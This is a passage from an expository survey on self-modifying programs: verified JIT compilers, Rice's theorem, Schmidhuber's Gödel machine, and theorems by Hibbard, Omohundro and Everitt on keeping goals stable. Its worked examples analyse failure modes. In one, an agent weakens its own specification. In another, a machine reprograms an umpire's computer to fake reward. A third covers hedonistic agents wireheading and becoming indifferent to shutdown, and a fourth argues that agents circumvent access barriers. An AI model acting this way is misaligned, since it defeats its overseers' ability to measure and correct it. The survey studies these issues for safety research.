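The solution is to treat the code as part of the memory that P and Q describe. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), credits the idea to a 1991 paper by Gerth, who applied it to small examples in a toy assembly language. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg applied it to more realistic machines in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). As Myreen describes their system, several blocks of code, possibly overlapping, may be associated with one address, and the proof must show that one of these blocks is in memory whenever execution reaches that address.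 Cai and colleagues formalised the system in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, and used it to verify many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors, including some that generate code as they run.

### A program of five instructions

The program below plays chess repeatedly and counts its wins. Each numbered cell holds one instruction, and play() plays one game and returns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

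```
0: jump 1
1: score := 0
2: cell[0] := "jump 3"
3: score := score + play()
4: jump 0
```

On the first pass, the program sets the score to 0 and then overwrites instruction 0, so that later passes skip this setup. The specification is that after every game, the score equals the number of games won.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches cell 0. Here, the invariant is that cells 1 to 4 hold the instructions shown and one of these is true:

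- **(a)** cell 0 holds "jump 1" and the program has not yet played a game;
- **(b)** cell 0 holds "jump 3" and the score equals the number of games won.

Before the write, (a) is true. Instruction 1 sets the score to 0, which is correct because the program hasn't played any games yet. Instruction 2 then changes cell 0 to "jump 3", so (b) is now true. Instruction 3 adds 1 to the score exactly when the program wins, which keeps the score correct, and instruction 4 returns to cell 0 with (b) still true. Every later pass starts with (b) true, jumps straight to instruction 3 and ends with (b) true. The proof also requires that play() not change the score or cells 0 to 4.

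Now suppose that instruction 2 is

```
2: cell[3] := "score := score + 1"
```

The machine also carries out this write, but cell 3 then no longer holds the instruction shown, so the invariant is false. The program's score is 1 even if it loses its first game or never plays one. A verifier would find the problem at instruction 2, before the program had recorded any wrong score.

A failed proof doesn't show that a rewrite is bad, because a harmless write can also break the invariant. If instruction 2 put "jump 3" into cell 1 instead of cell 0, the program would still skip the preparation on later passes and keep a correct score. But the invariant would fail because cell 1 had changed, and the verifier would need to find a different invariant.

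### A verified compiler that rewrites its own output

Myreen's proof accounts for the processor's instruction cache, which the five-instruction example leaves out. The cache holds copies of recent instructions, and a copy may be out of date after a write to memory. In the example, the processor might run the old "jump 1" on the second pass, even though cell 0 holds the right instruction. The program would then reset its score to 0 and lose any win from the first game.

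In Myreen's model of the x86 processor, instructions come from the cache, while ordinary reads and writes use memory. The cache can take in new values before any step, and a proof has to hold for every possible pattern of updates. The central rule is

{p} c {q} = {p ∗ code c} ∅ {q ∗ code c}.

The symbol ∗ means "and, in a separate part of the machine's state", and ∅ means that there is no code outside the conditions. The term "code c" means that c is in memory and the cache doesn't conflict with it, so code is just data that is safe to execute.

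Myreen used this logic to verify two just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code and then run the result. The input is a small language with eight instructions, such as push, subtract and jump. One version translates everything before it starts. The other translates on demand, and this is the one that rewrites its own code:

1. At first, each branch in the machine code contains a call to the code generator.
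2. When the program takes a branch for the first time, the generator checks a table to see whether it has already translated the destination.
3. If it hasn't, it translates the destination and the instructions around it, up to the nearest jumps.
4. It then overwrites the call with a direct jump, so the program does not need the generator the next time it takes that branch.

The invariant requires each branch to be either a call to the code generator or a direct jump to an address that the table lists for the destination. This is the same kind of either/or condition as in the chess example, applied to every branch at once. The invariant also requires the code generator to stay in memory. Myreen proved that each step of the input program preserves the invariant.

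The resulting theorem covers every input program that reaches its stop instruction. If there is enough memory, the compiled code always finishes with the stack of values that the input language's rules require. Cai and colleagues had proved only partial correctness, meaning that a program gives the right result if it finishes, and their model had no instruction cache. Myreen's work took about 4,500 new lines of proof scripts and supporting code, in addition to about 8,200 existing lines.

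Verification has since reached much larger systems. In 2011, Myreen and Davis presented a verified Lisp runtime, including a just-in-time compiler, that could run a theorem prover through a 4-gigabyte proof. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) reused the correctness proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler. But proofs about arbitrary self-modification are still rare. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a tool for verifying programs that change parts of individual instructions. The paper verifies one toy program in detail and only sketches a proof for a realistic "hot patcher", which repairs running software.

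### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for any nontrivial property of program behaviour, no general procedure can decide whether a given program has it. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not, as with always returning 0 for a lost game. The theorem concerns what programs do, so a procedure can still decide questions about their text, such as whether a program has more than a hundred lines.

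Kleene's recursion theorem gives a short proof that no checker can always halt and correctly decide whether a program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose such a checker D exists. Let a be a program with the property and b a program without it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own text and runs D on it, then behaves like b if D outputs yes and like a if D outputs no. D is wrong about q in both cases, so D cannot exist.

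This rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't affect the proof about the five-instruction program, which concerns one program, or Myreen's proof, which covers infinitely many input programs but only the one kind of rewrite the compiler makes. It also doesn't rule out a checker that leaves some cases undecided. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques* describes an automatic analyser that extracts memory-safety properties from machine code. Its developers proved the analyser correct in Coq and ran it on several of Cai and colleagues' self-modifying programs.

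An agent that has to approve its own successors can avoid bad rewrites by accepting only those it can verify, but it will then reject some good ones. In Moser and colleagues' terms, a gate that always halts can be sound but cannot in general also be complete.

### What the proofs take as given

All these proofs assume a model of the machine. Myreen and colleagues tested their x86 model extensively against real processors, which is good evidence that the model is accurate but not a proof. Intel's manual is ambiguous about which jumps make newly written code safe to run, so Myreen assumes that only a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache. The chess program's "jump 0" would not clear it, so the program's proof would fail in this model unless instruction 4 took its address from a register.

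The proofs also assume a specification that the program does not edit. Myreen's compiler overwrites the code it generates, but the rules of the input language, which define a correct result, are part of a theorem outside the running program. People can still get the specification wrong. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes using OpenAI's Codex to repair the proof of a memory manager after a change to the program invalidated the old invariant. It warns that if someone silently weakens the theorem or changes the specification, a correct proof can certify the wrong property.

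An agent that keeps its specification in writable memory could make such a change itself. Suppose the chess program replaced "the score equals the number of games won" with "the score is at least 0". The version that adds 1 without playing a game would then satisfy its specification, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does.

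## The view that a proof under the present goal is enough: the Gödel machine

The chess program at the end of the last section passed its own check by replacing its specification with a weaker one. A Gödel machine can also rewrite its specification, along with the rest of its software, but it makes a change only after proving that the change will improve its future as measured by its current specification. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised it until 2006. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential formulas in 1931.

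### The parts of the machine

The machine is a computer with a single life of T steps. Its whole memory at step t is a string of bits, the state s(t), and Env(t) is the state of its environment. A hardwired function F produces each state from the one before:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

The machine's state includes a clock, the latest input x, the current output y and the software p. Programs can rewrite p, but only the hardware can write to the clock and the input. A later version, in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), also allows the hardware to be a recurrent neural network, with p as its initial pattern of activation.

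The initial software, p(1), contains two programs. The solver, e(1), deals with the environment and can be any problem-solving method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for rewrites that provably help. Both serve a utility function, which is typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

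Here r(τ) is the reward input at step τ, and E_μ is the expected value under μ, the probability distribution that describes how the environment responds. μ may be unknown, but the machine has a set M of distributions that is supposed to contain μ. A designer can choose another formula for u, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average. Since u covers the machine's whole remaining life, steps spent searching for proofs count against its score.

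### Axioms and proof instructions

The searcher reasons from axioms stored in p(1), which come in six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory, for instance that the instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless there is a jump.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and output, and the value of certain inputs.
- Environment axioms restrict how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. They may describe it completely, or require only that it follow some computable distribution.
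- Uncertainty axioms supply probability theory, arithmetic and rules for handling strings.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including p(1).
- Utility axioms define u.

The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that the two-line Python program could print itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) build a self-improving program directly from Kleene's second recursion theorem and prove it equivalent to the Gödel machine, in a sense that concerns rewrites.

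To find proofs, the searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can read any part of the memory, but it can build a proof and propose a rewrite only through six instructions:

1. get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the current proof.
2. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n and adds the result. If the rule doesn't apply, the proof technique stops.
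3. delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory.
4. set-switchprog(m, n) copies part of the technique's working memory into switchprog, the variable that holds the proposed rewrite.
5. check() tests whether the last theorem in the proof justifies running switchprog.
6. state2theorem(m, n) reads memory cells m to n and adds their contents as a theorem.

A line can enter the proof only as an axiom, a valid inference or an observation, so the machine needs no separate proof checker.

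The sixth instruction lets the machine use facts it has observed but not derived, such as inputs from the environment or the result of a program it has just run. Reading a state can change it, a problem Sleight also faced. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 to read cells 6 to 9 yields the theorem that these cells held 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine uses the 5,555 steps in between to read the clock and check that the cells will not change while it reads them. If they might change, the instruction has no effect.

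### The target theorem

Running switchprog may overwrite all of p. The machine therefore runs it only if the last theorem in the proof has the following form, called the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The expression s ⊕ (switchbit = 1) is the state s with the bit switchbit set to 1. If switchbit is 1 at step t₁, switchprog runs; otherwise p carries on unchanged and keeps searching for other rewrites. The target theorem is thus the claim that switching at t₁ has higher utility than continuing unchanged.

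The time t₁ is needed because checking and switching take time. When check() finds a target theorem, it first checks whether it can still act before t₁. If it can, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and transfers control to switchprog. No other instruction can set switchbit or start switchprog.

### Searching by program probability

Schmidhuber's initial searcher goes through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. Listing all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The searcher gives each technique w a probability P(w). With K possible instructions, a technique of length l has probability K^(−l), so shorter ones are more probable. In each phase i = 1, 2, 3, and so on, the searcher runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i · P(w) steps,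 then undoes its effects on the working memory.

Suppose there are 10 instructions, and a technique 3 instructions long would produce the needed proof in 100 steps. Its probability is 1/1,000. It first runs in phase 10, for a single step, and does not get more than 100 steps until phase 17. The techniques' probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, not counting the undoing. The search therefore takes at most about 262,000 steps by the end of phase 17. If the technique were 6 instructions long, the search would continue until phase 27 and could take about 268 million steps.

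In general, if some technique proves a theorem of difficulty k within f(k) steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k)/P(w) steps. Since P(w) does not depend on k, Schmidhuber writes the bound as O(f(k)), meaning that the search time grows no faster than the technique's running time as problems get harder. This notation omits the factor 1/P(w), which was 1,000 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second.

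A searcher that remains in place after the first rewrite can keep the successful proof technique and spend half its time on new techniques that begin with it. It spends the other half on techniques that start from scratch, so a misleading early success does little harm.

### Why a proved rewrite beats waiting

A Gödel machine takes the first improvement it can prove, without waiting for a possibly better one. Schmidhuber justifies this with his Global Optimality Theorem. For any utility function that can be written as a formula, and assuming that the formal system is consistent, starting a switchprog that has passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

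The proof depends on the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the utility of leaving switchbit at 0. In that case the machine goes on running p, which includes the searcher, so this utility already counts every rewrite the searcher would later find and carry out, as well as the time that would take. If some later rewrite made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and the system could not prove it.

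Some numbers show how demanding this is. Let the machine live for 1,000,000 steps, with a solver that earns 1 unit of reward every 1,000 steps, so that it earns 1,000 if it never changes. The searcher takes up half the machine's time, so deleting it would let the solver run twice as fast. This rewrite costs 2,000 steps, after which the machine earns 1 unit every 500 steps:

(1,000,000 − 2,000)/500 = 1,996.

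If the unchanged machine would never find anything better, the comparison is 1,996 against 1,000 and the target theorem is true. But suppose that after 100,000 steps the searcher would find a way to make the solver four times as fast as it was at the start. Then waiting is worth

100,000/1,000 + 900,000/250 = 100 + 3,600 = 3,700,

and the rewrite that deletes the searcher fails the test. It would pass only if the fourfold speed-up were due after step 668,000, when too little of the machine's life would remain for it to pay off. It would also pass if the speed-up were unlikely enough. For example, if the discovery depended on an input with a 30% chance of arriving, waiting would have an expected value of only 1,810.

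Another rewrite takes the same 2,000 steps and doubles the solver's speed with better code, but leaves the searcher alone. If the searcher still makes its discovery at step 100,000, the machine earns 98,000/500 = 196 units before then and 3,600 afterwards. The total is 3,796, which is more than 3,700. It would still exceed 3,700 if the rewrite slowed the search, as long as the fourfold speed-up arrived before step 148,000.

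"Globally optimal" therefore means only that the switch beats everything the old program would have gone on to do. The new program may not be the best one possible, because there may be a tenfold speed-up that the searcher would never find. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does no harm.

To prove a target theorem, the machine has to set an upper limit on what its own continued search will achieve. In the example, it has not found the fourfold speed-up, but it still has to rule out any improvement that large before it can delete the searcher. Changes that leave most of the machine alone are easier to justify. If a rewrite only makes one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast, the new machine may go through the same proofs as the old one, but sooner. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can then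 prove that switching is better without calculating either utility.

Urgency can also keep a proof short. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 pm, the agent has no food and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is at least as good as continuing to think.

### What the theorem rests on

Consistency is too weak an assumption for the theorem's conclusion, because a consistent system can have false axioms. Suppose a hardware axiom gives an instruction's running time as 1 step when it is really 10. The machine could then prove a target theorem for a rewrite that uses this instruction everywhere and slows the machine down. The conclusion follows if the axioms are true.

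A false axiom can do even more damage once the machine observes itself. The state2theorem instruction adds observations to the proof, and an observation may contradict something that the false axiom implies. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for any switchprog. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble. If the axioms give an event a probability of 0.99 and it does not happen, no contradiction follows. Physical hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

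The theorem also assumes that the machine can reason about its own future proofs. If a rewrite keeps the searcher but changes what it will later prove, the machine needs some basis for relying on those later proofs. This is difficult because of the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent theory cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. The obstacle does not affect the Global Optimality Theorem, which concerns only rewrites that have already passed the test, but it may leave few rewrites that can pass.

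### Rewriting the evaluator

The utility function, the axioms and the target theorem are stored in p, so switchprog can overwrite them. Schmidhuber permits this only if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. For example, the machine might add theorems it has already derived to its axioms so that later proofs are shorter, or replace its utility function with a formula that gives the same values and takes less time to compute.

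The proof requirement can block a switch to a utility function with a different goal. Suppose switchprog would install the "return 1" function from the chess example. The present utility function might assign a value close to 0 to the future after the switch and 1,000 to the future without it, so the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber gives the same answer when asked whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards.

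This view depends on which copy of the utility function is used for scoring. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, write the function as u_s̄(s, c), the value of running continuation c from state s, where s̄ is the state that holds the function. If the formula took the function from s, the state under evaluation, a rewrite could raise its own score by installing a function that assigns higher values. They warn that this would destroy global optimality.

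Their formula does take the model of the environment from s, because the machine updates its model as it learns. When each instruction has only one possible result, the formula adds up the rewards expected at successive states, using each state's own model. A rewrite that replaced the model with one in which the machine is always winning therefore seems to raise the total, even though the utility function stays the same. To prevent this, the evaluating state would have to check changes to the model as well, allowing those that follow from new evidence.

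The machine can also gain by giving up proofs. In some environments, the best course is to repeat one simple rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. Schmidhuber calls these environments uninteresting and accepts that the machine may delete most of its software there, including the proof searcher. It then loses nothing by its own utility function, although it can no longer improve itself by proof.

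The hardware doesn't enforce the proof requirement after a switch, because the requirement is itself part of p. A successor could rewrite itself without proving anything. The only protection is the first proof, which concerns the utility of switching over the machine's whole remaining life, including every later change the successor makes. If one of these changes would be disastrous, the value of switching is lower and the target theorem may be false. Schmidhuber describes this as a collapse of all "meta-levels" into one. The machine doesn't need a second system to check how it improves itself, or a third to check the second, because a single comparison covers every later change.

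### When the goal is an input

The proof protects whatever goal the axioms define. Under one of Schmidhuber's sample reward axioms, the machine's total reward goes up by 3 whenever 11 is stored in two memory cells that only external inputs can change.

Suppose a designer uses this axiom for a chess-playing Gödel machine, and an umpire's computer sends the input 11, worth 3, after every win. A game takes 1,000 steps and the machine wins half its games, so over its lifetime of 1,000,000 steps it earns 500 × 3 = 1,500. It cannot write to the two cells itself, but its outputs reach the umpire's computer, and within 10,000 steps it could reprogram that computer to send 11 every 100 steps. In the remaining 990,000 steps it would receive 9,900 such inputs, worth 29,700.

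If the environment axioms describe the umpire's computer correctly, the target theorem for this rewrite is true, and the machine may be able to prove it. The proof and the check are sound. The flaw is in the designer's axiom, which identified winning with an input. Because the machine keeps this goal through every rewrite, it also keeps the flaw, and it counts as perfectly stable under Everitt and colleagues' definition. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber caution that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a "poor" program.

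The utility function could instead count games actually won on the board, because it takes the state of the environment as well as the state of the machine. The designer would then have to write axioms defining a board, a legal move and a win, and relating them to the machine's inputs. Any mistakes in those axioms would be just as well protected.

### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine would ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

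Moser and colleagues make the loss more precise. They call the Gödel machine a proof-carrying gate, meaning that it approves a change only if the change comes with a proof. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. To confirm that q improves on p, one must confirm that q outputs 1, which running q will eventually show, and that p does not, which running p will never show if p runs forever. So no program can list all the true improvements. A program can list all the provable ones by going through the proofs one by one, but that list must omit infinitely many true improvements, because if it omitted only finitely many, someone could complete it by adding them by hand.

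Schmidhuber replies that results of this kind concern infinite domains, while a real machine has a limited life with a limited number of events. He is right about the logic, since both sides of the target theorem are finite calculations if the machine's life is finite and the environment is known and computable. But simulating the rest of a life generally takes at least as many steps as living it, so the machine doesn't have time to prove the theorem that way and still has to find a shorter argument.

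The other reply is that, where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems hasty, since engineers adopt many changes based on tests. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm also relies on evidence rather than proof, and undoes self-modifications that measured rewards do not support. A machine that requires proof gains a guarantee but misses improvements that only tests support.

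A proof that a rewrite is beneficial shows only that it raises utility. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats both the running program and the proof searcher as parts of the machine's changing state. A Gödel machine is still an ordinary computer after many rewrites, and the paper distinguishes a proof that a rewrite raises utility from a proof that the machine can now decide questions beyond its resources.

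### The cost of search, and AIXI(t,l)

The closest earlier design is AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It also searches for proofs, but only once, before it starts to act. It examines every proof up to length L and keeps the programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle that provably never overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle it runs all of these programs (at most 2^l) and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

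The set-up takes time of order L · 2^L, and each cycle takes time of order t · 2^l. With L = 100, L · 2^L is about 10^32. These times are constants, so they disappear in the O() notation, but AIXI(t,l) can never reduce them because its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, and its utility function counts every step.

Schmidhuber describes a Gödel machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) as its solver, in an environment where the best policy is to keep pressing a lever. On its own, AIXI(t,l) would have to finish a set-up phase before it could start pressing, and it would receive no reward during that phase. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the Gödel machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

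But the advantage begins only with the first successful proof. Until then, the Gödel machine has its own large constant, 1/P(w). If the shortest useful technique had 1,000 instructions chosen from 10, this factor would be 10^1000. Schmidhuber estimates that the constants hidden in the older methods are typically much larger. He answers the objection that automated theorem proving is hard by saying that important proofs increasingly depend on it, and that people face the same limits where proofs are hard to find. The 2003 paper ends with a practical question relevant to the first proof: which generally useful theorems should a designer add to the axioms, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch?

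### Attempts to build one

In 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation of the Gödel machine. They found three obstacles in the original specification. Its utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to program. The target theorem does not specify how switchbit and switchprog are connected. The specification also leaves unclear where the state holds the environment, its distribution, the lifetime and the reward function.

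Their revision replaces future time steps with continuations. The new target theorem compares two of them:

u_s̄(s, {wait until t; switchprog}) > u_s̄(s, {scheduler}).

A third program, the scheduler, divides the machine's time between the solver and the searcher. The left side is the value of waiting until time t and then running the rewrite, and the right side is the value of carrying on as usual.

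Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to look for a true instance. The machine can work bottom-up, deriving theorems from its axioms until one has the right form. It can also work top-down, starting with a candidate rewrite, such as an optimisation that a modern compiler would make. It then runs both continuations on a sandboxed copy of its state, where a bad candidate does no harm, until it can settle the inequality or time t has passed.

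They also argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. At worst, the searcher takes a fixed share of the processing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for it. This is true until the first rewrite, after which harmlessness depends on whether the axioms are true.

Two years later, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that work on an actual Gödel machine was still under way. Steunebrink thought Sleight had solved the problem of giving a program access to its own running state. The remaining task was to take the rules Sleight uses to run programs and encode them in a program that Sleight itself runs, so that the searcher could reason about them. The rules were extremely simple, but Steunebrink thought Löb's theorem, the result behind the Löbian obstacle, might cause trouble. It was also an open question how automated theorem provers would handle proofs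 about running code that contains the prover and has limited time and memory.

Steunebrink was not too optimistic that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and simply wait. People might instead have to raise such systems like children, with frequent interaction, occasional tests and corrections. Steunebrink was therefore also working on AERA, an architecture designed to grow from a small initial program.

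More recent systems with "Gödel" in their names have mostly dropped the proof. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their review of the field that practical systems have replaced the guarantees of proof with statistical approximations. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as using a benchmark in place of the proof. The system that Wu, Yin and colleagues present in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) is closer to the original. It changes itself only when it has a statistical certificate of improvement, and it limits the total risk of error across all its changes. If the utility function is fixed, there is a high probability that the system's utility never falls, but the system isn't guaranteed to find any improvements.

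## The view that judging the future by the present utility function is enough

A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, and useful proofs may be hard or impossible to find. On another view, an agent can do without such proofs, because if it pursues a goal and can foresee the results of its actions, it already has a reason to keep that goal. Omohundro (2007) made this argument informally in *The Basic AI Drives*, and later papers turned it into theorems.

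### Why an agent would protect its goal

A change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does afterwards. When the agent considers a new utility function, it can judge it only by the function it has now. By that standard, a successor with a different goal will usually do worse, because it will spend its time on something else. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at the suggestion of an arsonist. It would then work against what it had valued.

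Omohundro also doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by denying the agent access to its code. The agent could build a second agent to run the changed program, or write an interpreter and run the changed program in that. If such barriers fail, stability has to come from the agent's own goals. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can rewrite themselves at will for much the same reason.

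The argument assumes that the agent predicts what its changed successor would do and that it scores this prediction with its present utility function.

### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a formal version. In this model, a policy π returns two things after each history h: an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′),

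where the last term is an average over the observations that may follow a′. The agent, π*, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 states that π* always picks itself as the next policy, under three assumptions: the discount γ is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

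The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π* switches to another policy, π′. The switch must be a strict improvement, so there is at least one observation after which π′ is worth more than π*. At that point both policies have the same history and so the same present utility. The difference must come from what they pick next, so π′ must pick a better pair than π*. This contradicts the definition of π*, which picks the best pair after every history.

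This may seem to forbid learning, since adopting a better model of the world also changes the agent. Hibbard replies that an agent has to judge a new predictive model by comparing both the new and old models with its past observations, not by using the old one to predict the future. The standard framework already includes that kind of updating.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues asked what happens when a designer gets one of the two premises wrong. In their model, each action a_t combines a world action, such as a chess move, with a choice of the agent's next policy, π_{t+1}, or of its next utility function, u_{t+1}. The two versions are nearly equivalent because an agent that picks a new utility function also picks a policy that is optimal for it, and any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that equals 1 whenever the last action was the one the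 policy prescribes.

Let h be the history at step t and h′ the history one step later, after the action and the resulting percept. Q is the value of taking an action, V is the value of following a policy, and E is the average over percepts that the agent expects. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions:

- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a_t) = E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]. The agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
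- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a_t) = E[u_t(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]. The agent scores the whole future with its present function, u_t, but assumes that its present policy, π, will go on choosing its actions.
- **Realistic:** Q(h, a_t) = E[u_t(h′) + γ V^{π_{t+1}}(h′)]. The agent scores the whole future with its present function and predicts that the policy it has just picked will choose its next action.

The last two keep u_t fixed however far ahead the agent looks.

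The chess agent that can replace its utility function with "return 1" shows the difference. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Suppose, under the original function, honest play earns an average of 0.6 a step and the careless play of a successor with no reason to win earns 0.1. Honest play forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and careless play forever is worth 1.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Value of installing "return 1" | Value of leaving the function alone |
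|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | present | present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present | successor's | 1.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent expects a 1 at every step, for a total of 10, and makes the change. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing honestly either way, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the good move it makes now, followed by careless play from the next step on, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it leaves its utility function alone. All three agents would earn 1.5 by the original function if they made the change, but only the realistic agent takes this into account.

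### The theorem for each agent

For hedonistic agents, a policy that installs "return 1" as its utility function at every step is provably optimal. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that value after any history, whatever world actions it takes. Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's behaviour, because that agent still scores the behaviour with the successor's utility function. They suggest that in the worst case the agent then cares only about surviving to collect its 1s, and that in a milder case it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off.

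Two policies that differ only in which successor they name at one step provably have the same ignorant value. Neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs depend on the record of modifications, and the agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions, so it predicts the same future under both policies. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore rewrite itself in any way, including one that wrecks it. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents whose designers assumed that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

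For realistic agents, the theorem is that an optimal first policy, π₁, guarantees the stability condition from the first section. The proof goes step by step:

1. The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at step t acts optimally but names a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some percept.
3. That successor does no better than π₁ after any other percept, because π₁ is optimal.
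4. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so the successor's average value is strictly lower than that of π₁.
5. Naming π₁ would therefore have been a better action, which contradicts the assumption that the policy at step t acts optimally.

Part of this is true almost by definition, as Everitt and colleagues admit. A realistic value function is the expected total of u₁, accounting for the effects of rewrites, so an agent that maximises it scores well on u₁. The theorem adds that good behaviour passes from each policy to the next, but only for histories that the agent's own actions can lead to. A successor may prescribe a terrible action in situations that arise only after an action it never takes. The theorem does not rule out that terrible action if a hardware fault leads to such a situation.

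### What this adds to Hibbard's result

Hibbard's agent also uses a realistic value function, but it changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better, because Hibbard sees no reason for an agent to make a rewrite that gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues drop this rule and let the agent break ties in any way. A realistic agent may then rewrite itself often, but every policy it could switch to in a tie is as good as its current one.

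The tie-breaking rule matters because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents. If an ignorant agent assigns a value of 6 both to modifying itself and to staying unchanged, and breaks ties by staying unchanged, it will never modify itself, even though it has no idea what a modification would do. Hibbard's proposition therefore establishes only that one optimal policy is safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are safe, and a designer needs this stronger result if nobody knows which one the agent will end up with.

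### Does the "only if" hold?

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. The "if" follows from the theorem about realistic agents, under its assumptions, but the "only if" is a stronger claim than the other two theorems support.

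Those theorems show only that some optimal policies are bad, not that all of them are. A hedonistic chess agent could install "return 1" and keep playing its best moves forever, because its new function values all moves equally. It could also install a function that gives 1 only for sound moves, and then play soundly for a total of 10. An ignorant agent may never modify itself. The claim is defensible if "harmless" means that no optimal policy does harm, and Everitt and colleagues do say they want a guarantee "that things cannot go wrong".

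Even on that reading, the theorems compare only a few value functions, all with utilities that don't depend on the record of modifications. An ignorant agent whose utility function included a large enough penalty for each rewrite would not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues avoid such a penalty because it would also block useful rewrites. Its drawback is a good reason to prefer realistic agents, but it doesn't make realistic valuation necessary for safety.

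### What the realistic agent needs

The stability theorem assumes that the first policy is exactly optimal, so it doesn't cover agents that are only nearly optimal. It also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are modifications. If the chess agent mistook the instruction to replace its utility function for an ordinary illegal move, it would be as vulnerable as an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

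Another assumption is that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utilities depend on modifications. This excludes the three exceptions to goal preservation that Omohundro lists. First, an agent might have a utility function about its own utility function, such as one that counts the time during which the stored function has the value zero. Second, storing the function might take so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Third, if other agents can see the function, an agent might add a term that values revenge and show it to its opponents to deter an attack. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman.

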